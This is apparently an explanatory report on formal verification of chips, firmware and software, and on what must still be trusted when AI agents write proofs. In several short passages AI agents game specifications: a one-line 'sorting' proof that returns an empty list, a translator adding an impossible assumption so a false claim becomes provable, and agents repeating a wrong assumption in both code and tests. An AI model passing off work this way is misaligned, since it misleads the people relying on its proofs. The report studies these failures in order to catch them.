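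Most of the work comes from letting the solver start in any state. It may start from one that the real circuit can never reach, such as a state where the second stage is marked as both multiplying and dividing, and report a fault that cannot happen. The engineer then has to add the invariant that the two marks never appear together, and prove that every clock cycle preserves it.

### What chipmakers prove, and what others have added

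Chip companies have used formal verification for longer than most software companies, partly because they cannot easily repair a chip after selling it. A fault in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium cost the company $475 million in 1994, and Intel went on to prove much of its arithmetic circuitry correct. Circuits also suit automatic proof tools because they have a fixed number of bits and lack the changing linked data structures found throughout a kernel.

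In everyday practice, engineers specify properties of single blocks, for example that a queue never overflows, and run a commercial checker on them. A licence costs six figures per user, according to a forum post titled *Verifying a Caliptra Boot-FSM Bug with Mununu*. Engineers can also use ready-made sets of properties to check a whole core against its instruction set. *Formal verification of low-power RISC-V processors* describes one that works with any vendor's checker and, according to its developers, takes minutes to set up.

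The best public example of a full proof is for Ibex, an open-source 32-bit RISC-V core about as simple as the two-stage pipeline above. lowRISC's *Open Source Correctness Proof for Ibex* explains that the proof, which has some caveats, once needed a commercial checker but now runs entirely on free tools. It takes less than 45 minutes on a good machine and reruns whenever somebody changes the design. A proof that needs so little manual repair would have saved the seL4 team years, although an engineer still has to step in when a change breaks an invariant.

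Fast processors are far harder to verify. They have hundreds of instructions in progress at once, execute them out of order, and guess which way branches will go, so both abs and the invariants become enormous. No maker of fast commercial processors has published a full proof of one. RTLPrecheck's *BOOM RISC-V Out-of-Order Core* (2026) reports a more limited result for an open-source design of 187,356 lines. An automatic tool generated all 1,784 properties and proved 97.1% of them in 46 minutes. RTLPrecheck also planted a three-line bug that permanently froze the processor if an exception and a wrong branch guess arrived in the same tick, and says simulation never triggered it.

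Most of the categories RTLPrecheck lists are local, such as whether an index stays within a block of memory. They resemble the no-crash proofs for software libraries, because a core could satisfy them all and still add numbers incorrectly. Their narrow scope makes them easy to generate, but it also means they do not support a kernel proof the way the Ibex theorem could.

A fault in a processor core can defeat a kernel's isolation. In 2024, researchers at the CISPA institute in Germany found that certain vector instructions on a fast RISC-V processor made by T-Head ignored the page tables. Any program could use them to write to any physical address, including the kernel's memory. The seL4 integrity theorem does not hold on that chip, and checking those instructions against the RISC-V model would have exposed the problem.

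In principle, a software proof that assumes the chip follows a model can be combined with a processor proof that the chip does follow it. Nobody can do this for seL4 yet, because Ibex has no page tables and so cannot run seL4. The hardware contract for time protection would also need its own proof.

### Capabilities in hardware

CHERI, a design from Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, builds capabilities into the processor. An ordinary pointer is just a number, and a program can turn any number into a pointer. A CHERI pointer also carries the limits of the memory it may reach and a set of permissions, and the processor checks both at every access.

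On a CHERI machine, pointers are capabilities, which carry the bounds of the memory they can access. If a faulty network driver copies a long packet into a 1,500-byte buffer, the write fails at the first byte past the end, so the attacker's data cannot overwrite adjacent memory. A hidden bit marks each genuine capability in memory. If a program overwrites any part of a capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the bit, and the program can no longer use the capability as a pointer.

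seL4's capabilities separate programs from one another, whereas CHERI's can separate parts of the same program. They could, for example, keep a malicious package away from the rest of the process it was loaded into, which no seL4 theorem does. Programmers have to recompile their software, and sometimes change it, to get this protection.

Storing the address and both limits in full would triple the size of every pointer, so CHERI compresses the limits into a format similar to floating point. If nine bits record a length, lengths up to 511 bytes are exact, and longer ones are rounded up to a multiple of a larger unit. A 1,501-byte buffer takes 376 four-byte units, or 1,504 bytes, so the memory allocator must leave the last three bytes unused. If the circuit that unpacks the limits rounds the wrong way, a program can gain access to a neighbouring program's data.

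Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) verified CHERIoT-Ibex, Microsoft's open-source extension of the Ibex core for small devices. They describe this as the first comprehensive verification of a processor with compressed capabilities. They extended Sail's tools to translate the instruction-set model automatically into SystemVerilog, then used a commercial checker to compare it with the circuit. Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* notes that the proofs are unbounded, which means they cover runs of any length.

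Their theorem shows that the circuit follows the CHERIoT specification. Whether such a specification protects memory is a separate question. Researchers led from Cambridge addressed that question for Morello, Arm's experimental CHERI processor, with an Isabelle proof about its instruction-set model. It shows that no code, however it behaves, can obtain capabilities beyond those it could already reach until it passes control to something more privileged. A buyer of a chip with both kinds of proof would still have to trust the software that hands out the first capabilities.

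### Firmware

Boot firmware gets less attention than kernels, although the kernel depends on it. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project that most server firmware is based on. An unreleased Anthropic model found the flaw, and Google found it independently, according to MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026). The fix may take months to reach machines in use because firmware suppliers have to adopt it, board makers have to adapt it for each model, and owners have to install it and restart their servers.

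Much firmware should be easier to verify than a kernel. The code that runs first after power-on does one job on one processor core, serves no users and then stops. In 2018 Amazon engineers described using CBMC, a bounded model checker for C, to prove the initial boot code in AWS data centres free of memory errors. Access is the harder problem for outsiders, because most manufacturers keep their firmware's source secret and sign the firmware, so an owner cannot install a proved replacement.

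Intel has published the source code of one important piece, the TDX Module, which, like Arm's Realm Management Monitor, protects guests from the hypervisor that runs them. Researchers from Munich and Taiwan worked with the company to apply existing automatic verifiers to 22 of its functions without changing the code. Intel's *From Benchmarks to Proofs* describes how they adapted the method to firmware. Verifiers for C cannot interpret instructions that operate hardware, so the researchers replaced those instructions with abstractions that allow every result the real hardware can produce, and some it cannot. Code that is safe for all of these results is therefore safe for the real ones. If the verifier reports a failure that the hardware could never cause, someone has to make the abstraction more precise.

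*A Case Study in Firmware Verification on Intel TDX Module* (Lee, 2026) reports that the tools it tested together solved only 59% of the study's 418 tasks, leaving about 170 unsolved. The tools were ordinary solvers. The study did not test language models, which could perhaps supply the missing invariants. The researchers have published the tasks, so others can try them.

#### Proving which firmware is running

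Even an unproved machine can at least reveal which firmware it started. A root of trust is a small component that does this, and a scheme called DICE shows how it works. Each chip contains a secret, s₀, which only the first code to run can read. That code computes a new secret from s₀ and a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the firmware:

`s₁ = H(s₀, hash of the firmware)`

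The code then blocks access to s₀ until the next restart and passes s₁ to the firmware, which uses it to make a signing key. Tampering with the firmware changes s₁ and therefore the key, so a remote computer that expects the old key detects the change. But if the first code doesn't erase its copy of s₀, malicious firmware can work out the secret that honest firmware would have received and impersonate the honest firmware.

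Researchers have verified this kind of code, which is short and has a precise purpose. DICE* (2021), by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Davis, is an implementation proved to have no memory errors, follow its specification and avoid common timing leaks. Caliptra, a root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed for server chips, includes both circuits and firmware. It is open source, so outsiders can check its design, as the forum post on its boot logic shows.

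A root of trust identifies firmware but does not show that it is free of flaws. The copies of EDK II that contained the 18-year-old flaw had the expected hashes. Keeping attackers out also requires a proof of the firmware itself.

### What people could prove about a GPU

Nobody is close to a full proof of a graphics processor (GPU). These chips contain thousands of arithmetic units, and Nvidia does not publish a full description of the machine instructions its GPUs execute, so outsiders cannot write an instruction-set model for them. AMD does publish such descriptions, so outsiders can model the instruction sets of its GPUs.

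A server that runs agents for several customers can do without most of that proof. If the GPU adds two numbers incorrectly, only the customer using it gets a wrong answer. For isolation, the designer can treat the whole GPU as hostile and confine it with the IOMMU. Someone then has to prove three properties:

- The IOMMU's circuits enforce its tables, and the software that fills in those tables never maps one guest's memory for another guest's device.
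- The GPU's firmware accepts only authorised updates, so that one customer cannot leave behind a modified version for the next.
- The firmware clears every byte of the GPU's memory and registers before another customer gets access.

The last two are statements about firmware, and Nvidia has begun using better methods for it. In 2018 it started moving some security-critical firmware from C to SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language. SPARK's tools use solvers to prove that a program has no buffer overflows or arithmetic errors, and programmers can add contracts to prove stronger properties. The public account of this work is a case study by AdaCore, which sells the tools. Nvidia keeps most of the firmware private, so customers cannot tell which parts have proofs or what was proved.

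If several customers share one GPU, someone must also prove that the circuits dividing it are correct, and only the manufacturer can do that. An operator can avoid relying on those circuits by giving each customer a whole GPU, but then pays for capacity that may sit idle.

### What a proof cannot reach

A proof about a circuit design covers only the chips that match the design. Factories test chips before selling them, but some defects pass the tests or develop later. Engineers at Meta reported in 2021 that one faulty processor core computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156, though it did most other sums correctly. Google reported in the same year that it typically found a few such cores in every several thousand machines. A proof about the design could not have exposed these faults, because they were not in the design. OpenNET notes that the no-crash proofs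 for software libraries also leave out abnormal hardware.

Tampering is harder to detect because the attacker chooses a change that tests will miss. Someone in a factory could add a few transistors that do nothing until a particular number appears in a register. Inspecting a chip for such a change usually destroys it, and the buyer learns little about the other chips if an attacker altered only a few.

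People with physical access have cheaper options. They can briefly disturb a chip's power supply so that the chip skips an instruction, such as the one that rejects a bad signature. In 2025 researchers at KU Leuven placed a $50 device between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to defeat the memory encryption that Intel and AMD use to protect guests from the machine's owner. The processor worked as designed, but the design did not account for a memory module that seemed normal and redirected addresses.

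Proofs can still cover physical faults that someone has described in advance. Some chips for cars and security devices run two copies of a core side by side and raise an alarm when their results differ. An engineer can prove that if any single bit flips in one copy, the alarm sounds before the wrong result leaves the chip. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who flips the same bit in both copies at once. Designers often run the second copy a few clock cycles behind the first, so that one disturbance is less likely to affect both in the same way.

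## What still has to be trusted when proofs are cheap

A checked proof about a chip, a kernel or a compression library shows that a theorem follows from certain definitions. The theorem may still be the wrong one, the definitions may not match the real machine or programming language, and the proof checker may have a bug. The seL4 team spent years on these questions for a single kernel. AI agents now produce checked theorems much faster than people can examine them.

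### A true theorem about the wrong thing

Suppose a programmer asks an agent for a sorting function with a proof that it works, and the agent submits this:

```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []
theorem sort_works (xs : List Nat) : Sorted (sort xs)
```

The function ignores its input and returns an empty list, which has no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof takes one line, and Lean correctly accepts it. As in Heiser's sorting example, the theorem doesn't require every number to occur as often in the result as in the input.

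Even with that requirement, the specification can allow something people don't want. A shop might sort its orders by date and then by customer, expecting each customer's orders to stay in date order. A function that shuffles each customer's orders still meets the specification, because it returns a list sorted by customer that contains the same orders.

Mistakes are harder to spot in a theorem's assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers gave a language model a deliberately false claim to translate into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything can be proved from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. The researchers saw this in every specially trained translator they tested, and most often in those best at translating true statements.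 Similarly, if a function's precondition can never hold, the function can be proved to meet any specification.

More proof checkers do not help when the theorem itself is misstated. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a misleading version that in effect asked for primes p and q such that p + q − n = 0. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and p = q = 3 works for every even n from 6 upwards. Karazoupis tried 999,998 values of n, and 3 + 3 equalled n only when n was 6. All six checkers in Lean's online service correctly accepted the proof, because it does prove the misleading version.

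### Programs that differ from their models

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the zlib compression software, and proofs about it. One theorem guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any data of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent testing it would not learn of the proofs and give up. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours.

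In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. An attacker can make a 156-byte ZIP file whose header gives the size of its contents as 2^64 − 1. Adding 24 gives 2^64 + 23, which wraps round to 23 in 64-bit arithmetic. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and reads the file's data into them and past their end.

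The theorems about lean-zip are still true. They cover Lean's mathematical arrays, which can have any length, but not the runtime. The oversized number reached the runtime through lean-zip's ZIP header parser, which nobody had proved anything about. The same parser let a file with a claimed size of several exabytes crash the program.

A model can also stop matching the code when the code changes. Category Labs develops Monad, a blockchain whose computers agree on the order of transactions before carrying them out. When they accept a transaction, they know only the balances from three blocks earlier, and the sender may have spent the money since. Monad therefore reserves 10 MON, its currency, in most accounts to pay fees. In July 2025, before the code existed, a proof in Rocq that took four weeks showed that under this design every accepted transaction can pay its fee.

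While some programmers were writing the reserve code, others were changing how Monad runs transactions in parallel. Under the new scheme, the software runs a transaction on a guessed balance and keeps the result even if the real balance is different, as long as it is large enough. Suppose the software guesses that Alice has 100 MON and runs a transaction that takes 85, leaving 15, which is above the reserve. But an earlier transaction in the same block has taken 10, so Alice really started with 90 and now has 5. The transaction should fail, but the software keeps it because 90 is more than 85 and the reserve code never recorded that its check depended on the exact balance. If Alice's next transaction has a fee of 8 MON, she can't pay it, and the computer processing the block halts.

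A bug of this kind crashed one computer on Monad's test network. The others kept running because the bug appears only when transactions overlap in particular ways. Category Labs fixed it long before the public launch and later proved that the C++ function matches the model. That proof would have exposed the bug.

Agents that write a model by reading the code make mistakes too. In ZooKeeper, a program that lets a group of servers elect a leader, a server's new vote overwrites its old one. One AI-written model counted both votes, according to Tolmach and Klaus. On the benchmark this example comes from, models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for matching the real code.

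The model of the programming language matters as much. Part of Monad's code stored two 32-byte slots side by side and loaded both by reading 64 bytes from the start of the first. The slots are adjacent in memory, but the C++ standard does not let a program run past the end of one array into the next, so a compiler may assume that this never happens. Category Labs wrote a small program that wrote past the end of one slot, replacing the 123 stored in the next with 0. The optimised program still returned 123. The team's model of C++ includes this rule, which is how they found the fault in Monad. The code would have passed verification under a model that treated memory as a plain row of bytes.

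### When the proof checker is wrong

A soundness bug lets a proof checker accept a false theorem. One such bug is enough to undermine trust in every proof the checker accepts, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The Signal proof and Zellic's x86 proof both depend on Lean's checker, which had several such bugs this summer.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

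de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains the cause. Lean's checker converts some definitions of data types into a simpler form before examining them. Parameters that the definition never used disappeared in the conversion, so the checker did not look at what was in them, and the disproof hid an invalid expression there. nanoda did look there, but its older versions failed to check one name in a certain kind of expression, and the disproof used exactly that kind. Bailey's project had fixed this a week earlier. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report.

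In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in security to find more mistakes in Lean's checker, all of which nanoda caught. nanoda did accept a false proof based on another of that month's bugs, according to Lean's release notes. Then Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking a nonsensical proof as correct because of a fault in the function that cuts pieces out of text. That fault was in the code around the checker's rules, which were themselves sound. De Moura said such attacks are "going to keep happening", according to the security site Openwall (2026).

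Independent checkers are the traditional defence, but Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that they are worthwhile. Paulson, who created Isabelle, knew of no case in which a separate checker had caught an error that the main one let through, and compares the practice to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Paulson thinks the deeper problem is that systems like Lean put too much into the checker. But two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda rejects all the mistakes Selsam found. Fooling both checkers with the Collatz disproof also took two unrelated bugs. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle, on which the seL4 proof depends, has had soundness bugs too.

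Claude has since written con-leche, a checker for Lean, and proved it correct, with Joachim Breitner of the Lean team supervising closely. The theorem is that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one. When checking Lean's main mathematical library, it executes 31% fewer instructions than the official checker.

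Trusting con-leche still requires trusting the official checker, which checked con-leche's proof, and the Lean runtime, which con-leche runs on and which had the buffer overflow. According to de Moura, Breitner addressed the runtime problem by having AI translate con-leche into Rust and using Aeneas to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Con-ron would probably reject a false theorem that exploits Lean's compiler or runtime. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people who wanted to check it used con-leche.

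The external checkers cannot yet handle the largest Lean projects, one of which already has more than 50 million lines.

Even so, the checker is probably the least worrying thing people have to trust. Fixing a bug in it protects every proof that anyone rechecks, whereas each new program can have its own wrong specification. Agents also do not seem to exploit bugs in the checker on their own. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to.

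### Who reads the trusted lines

Nobody has to read the proofs, but according to *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), people still have to judge whether the formal version of each standard matches the original, whether the team proved the right properties, and what the proofs assume.

Proving has become much faster, but this kind of judgement has not. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that people needed about 20 work-years to produce the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, which has about 500,000 lines. In September, AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The Signal agents produced 6.5 million lines of proof in four weeks, while an expert would need 13 working weeks to read the 26,000 trusted lines at 50 lines an hour.

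The total amount of specification to read may also grow, because people tend to verify more programs when proofs take less work, and most programs need some specification of their own.

Approving an agent's draft of a specification, as the experts did for Signal, saves a lot of writing. But it is different from working out what the program should do, and reviewers can easily miss omissions. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software written by agents, warns that an agent that writes both the code and its tests can repeat one wrong assumption in both. Suppose an agent misreads a standard and stores the bytes of a number in the wrong order. If the agent also writes the specification, then the code, proof and tests will all agree with it, but the program won't be able to communicate with others that follow the standard.

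A second model can review the first one's work, but this helps less than it seems to. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of AI-written specifications for Rust code in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults. Three judges would all miss only one fault in 64 if their mistakes were independent, but models with similar training probably tend to miss the same faults. Category Labs repeatedly gave Claude Opus 4.8 the code with the balance bug, and the model never found it.

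Keles argues that reputation used to fill part of this gap. When experts announced that seL4 or a compiler was verified, other people assumed that the theorem was worth proving, because nobody would spend years on a trivial one. Reviewers then examined the work, and other projects built on it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, and there are not a thousand times as many reviewers. Mathematicians have the same problem. OpenAI's release in October contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that Lean's check of AI-written code means little until certain tests have been run, and that nobody has run them systematically on that release.

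### Whether specifications are now the bottleneck

Keles and the engineers at Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, conclude that the hard part has moved from proofs to specifications. Tolmach and Klaus, who work there, give the example of a queue that several threads share. Before proving anything, someone has to decide whether the queue only has to avoid memory errors or must also release items in the order they arrived, whether the proof must allow for the computer running out of memory, and which operations another thread may interrupt. These choices depend on what the queue is for.

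Generic properties take less work to specify. "No run of this program reads or writes memory it shouldn't" means the same for an image viewer as for a database, so once someone has modeled the language or processor, the definition can be reused. The no-crash proofs for 239 fuzz tests needed very little specification of their own and exposed exploitable bugs. The lean-zip test also supports this approach, since fuzzers found no memory errors in the part that had proofs.

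Even a proof of memory safety relies on preconditions where one piece of code calls another, for example that a buffer has room for the bytes a function copies into it. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports 22 theorems about parts of a decompression library installed on most Linux machines. Agents wrote the proofs over 1,595 sessions, people kept control of the specifications and models, and the work exposed undefined behaviour when the decoder receives no input. The theorems depend on preconditions that the rest of the library has to meet. They also wouldn't have stopped the library's best-known security failure, in 2024, when someone with maintainer access hid a backdoor in its releases, because a backdoor can be free of memory errors.

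For software that parses untrusted files, generic properties are the place to start. Specifications will limit what people can prove about a bank's transfer rules or an agent's permissions. Keles compares software to a car, where a database is like the engine and a user interface is like the seat. An engineer can define precisely what an engine should do, but has no formula for a good seat. Kernels, cryptographic libraries and firmware are mostly like the engine.

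The top-level statement of isolation between guests on a server is also short. The underlying descriptions of the processor and the programming language make up most of what people have to trust there.

### Testing a specification before relying on it

People can test a specification much as they test a program. They can catch an impossible assumption by asking for one example that satisfies it. No whole number x satisfies 3^x = 5, so this test would have exposed the error in the false claim immediately.

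Planting bugs in a program can show that its specification is too weak. Someone can change the sorting function so that it drops the largest number and returns [1, 2] for the input [3, 1, 2]. If the specification requires only an ordered result, the broken function still passes, and the programmer learns that the specification is missing a requirement. DeepMind's trial with two old Signal bugs tested its specifications in a similar way. This method reveals only weaknesses that let through the kinds of bugs people think of planting.

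To look for differences between a model and the code, Tolmach and Klaus recommend turning the model into a runnable program, running both programs on the same generated inputs, and comparing the results. Engineers at Runtime Verification did this with a piece of Linux code they had rewritten in Rust, then used Lean to show that the new version was free of one class of bug. The comparison can't show that two programs always agree, but it is easy enough to repeat after every change.

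Category Labs also found it useful to look for a counterexample before attempting a proof. Its engineers watched agents spend days trying to prove false theorems, then quickly find a counterexample when asked for one. Claude Opus 4.8, which had missed the balance bug when reviewing the code, missed it again when given a formal specification and asked for a proof sketch. It found the bug when asked for a counterexample to the same specification. This example covers only one bug and one model, but the team now writes the specification first, asks for counterexamples, corrects the design, asks again, and only then attempts a proof.

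Writing a specification can be valuable even if nobody finishes the proof. Runtime Verification's *Posts by Natalie Klaus* describes specifying the parts of Linux that isolate containers from one another. Working out what one security filter should see revealed a way to bypass it, and the official Linux code had a fix within a day. Klaus also found that AI sped up the proofs but sometimes got the specification wrong.

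*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) points out that letting agents write specifications is riskier than letting them write proofs, so teams such as DeepMind's lock a specification once people have approved it. Lean's developers provide a tool called comparator for judging proofs from untrusted authors, but Lean (2026) reports that the Collatz bug worked even in comparator.

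Specifications that many projects share get more scrutiny per line. Hales counts over 700 contributors to Lean's mathematical library, which has more than 100,000 definitions. A mistake in a common definition tends to surface when somebody fails to prove an obvious fact about it. Cryptographic standards come closest to this in software, because one formal version can serve every implementation on every processor, and the standards often include example values to test it against. Developers of file systems and network drivers mostly still have to write their own specifications.
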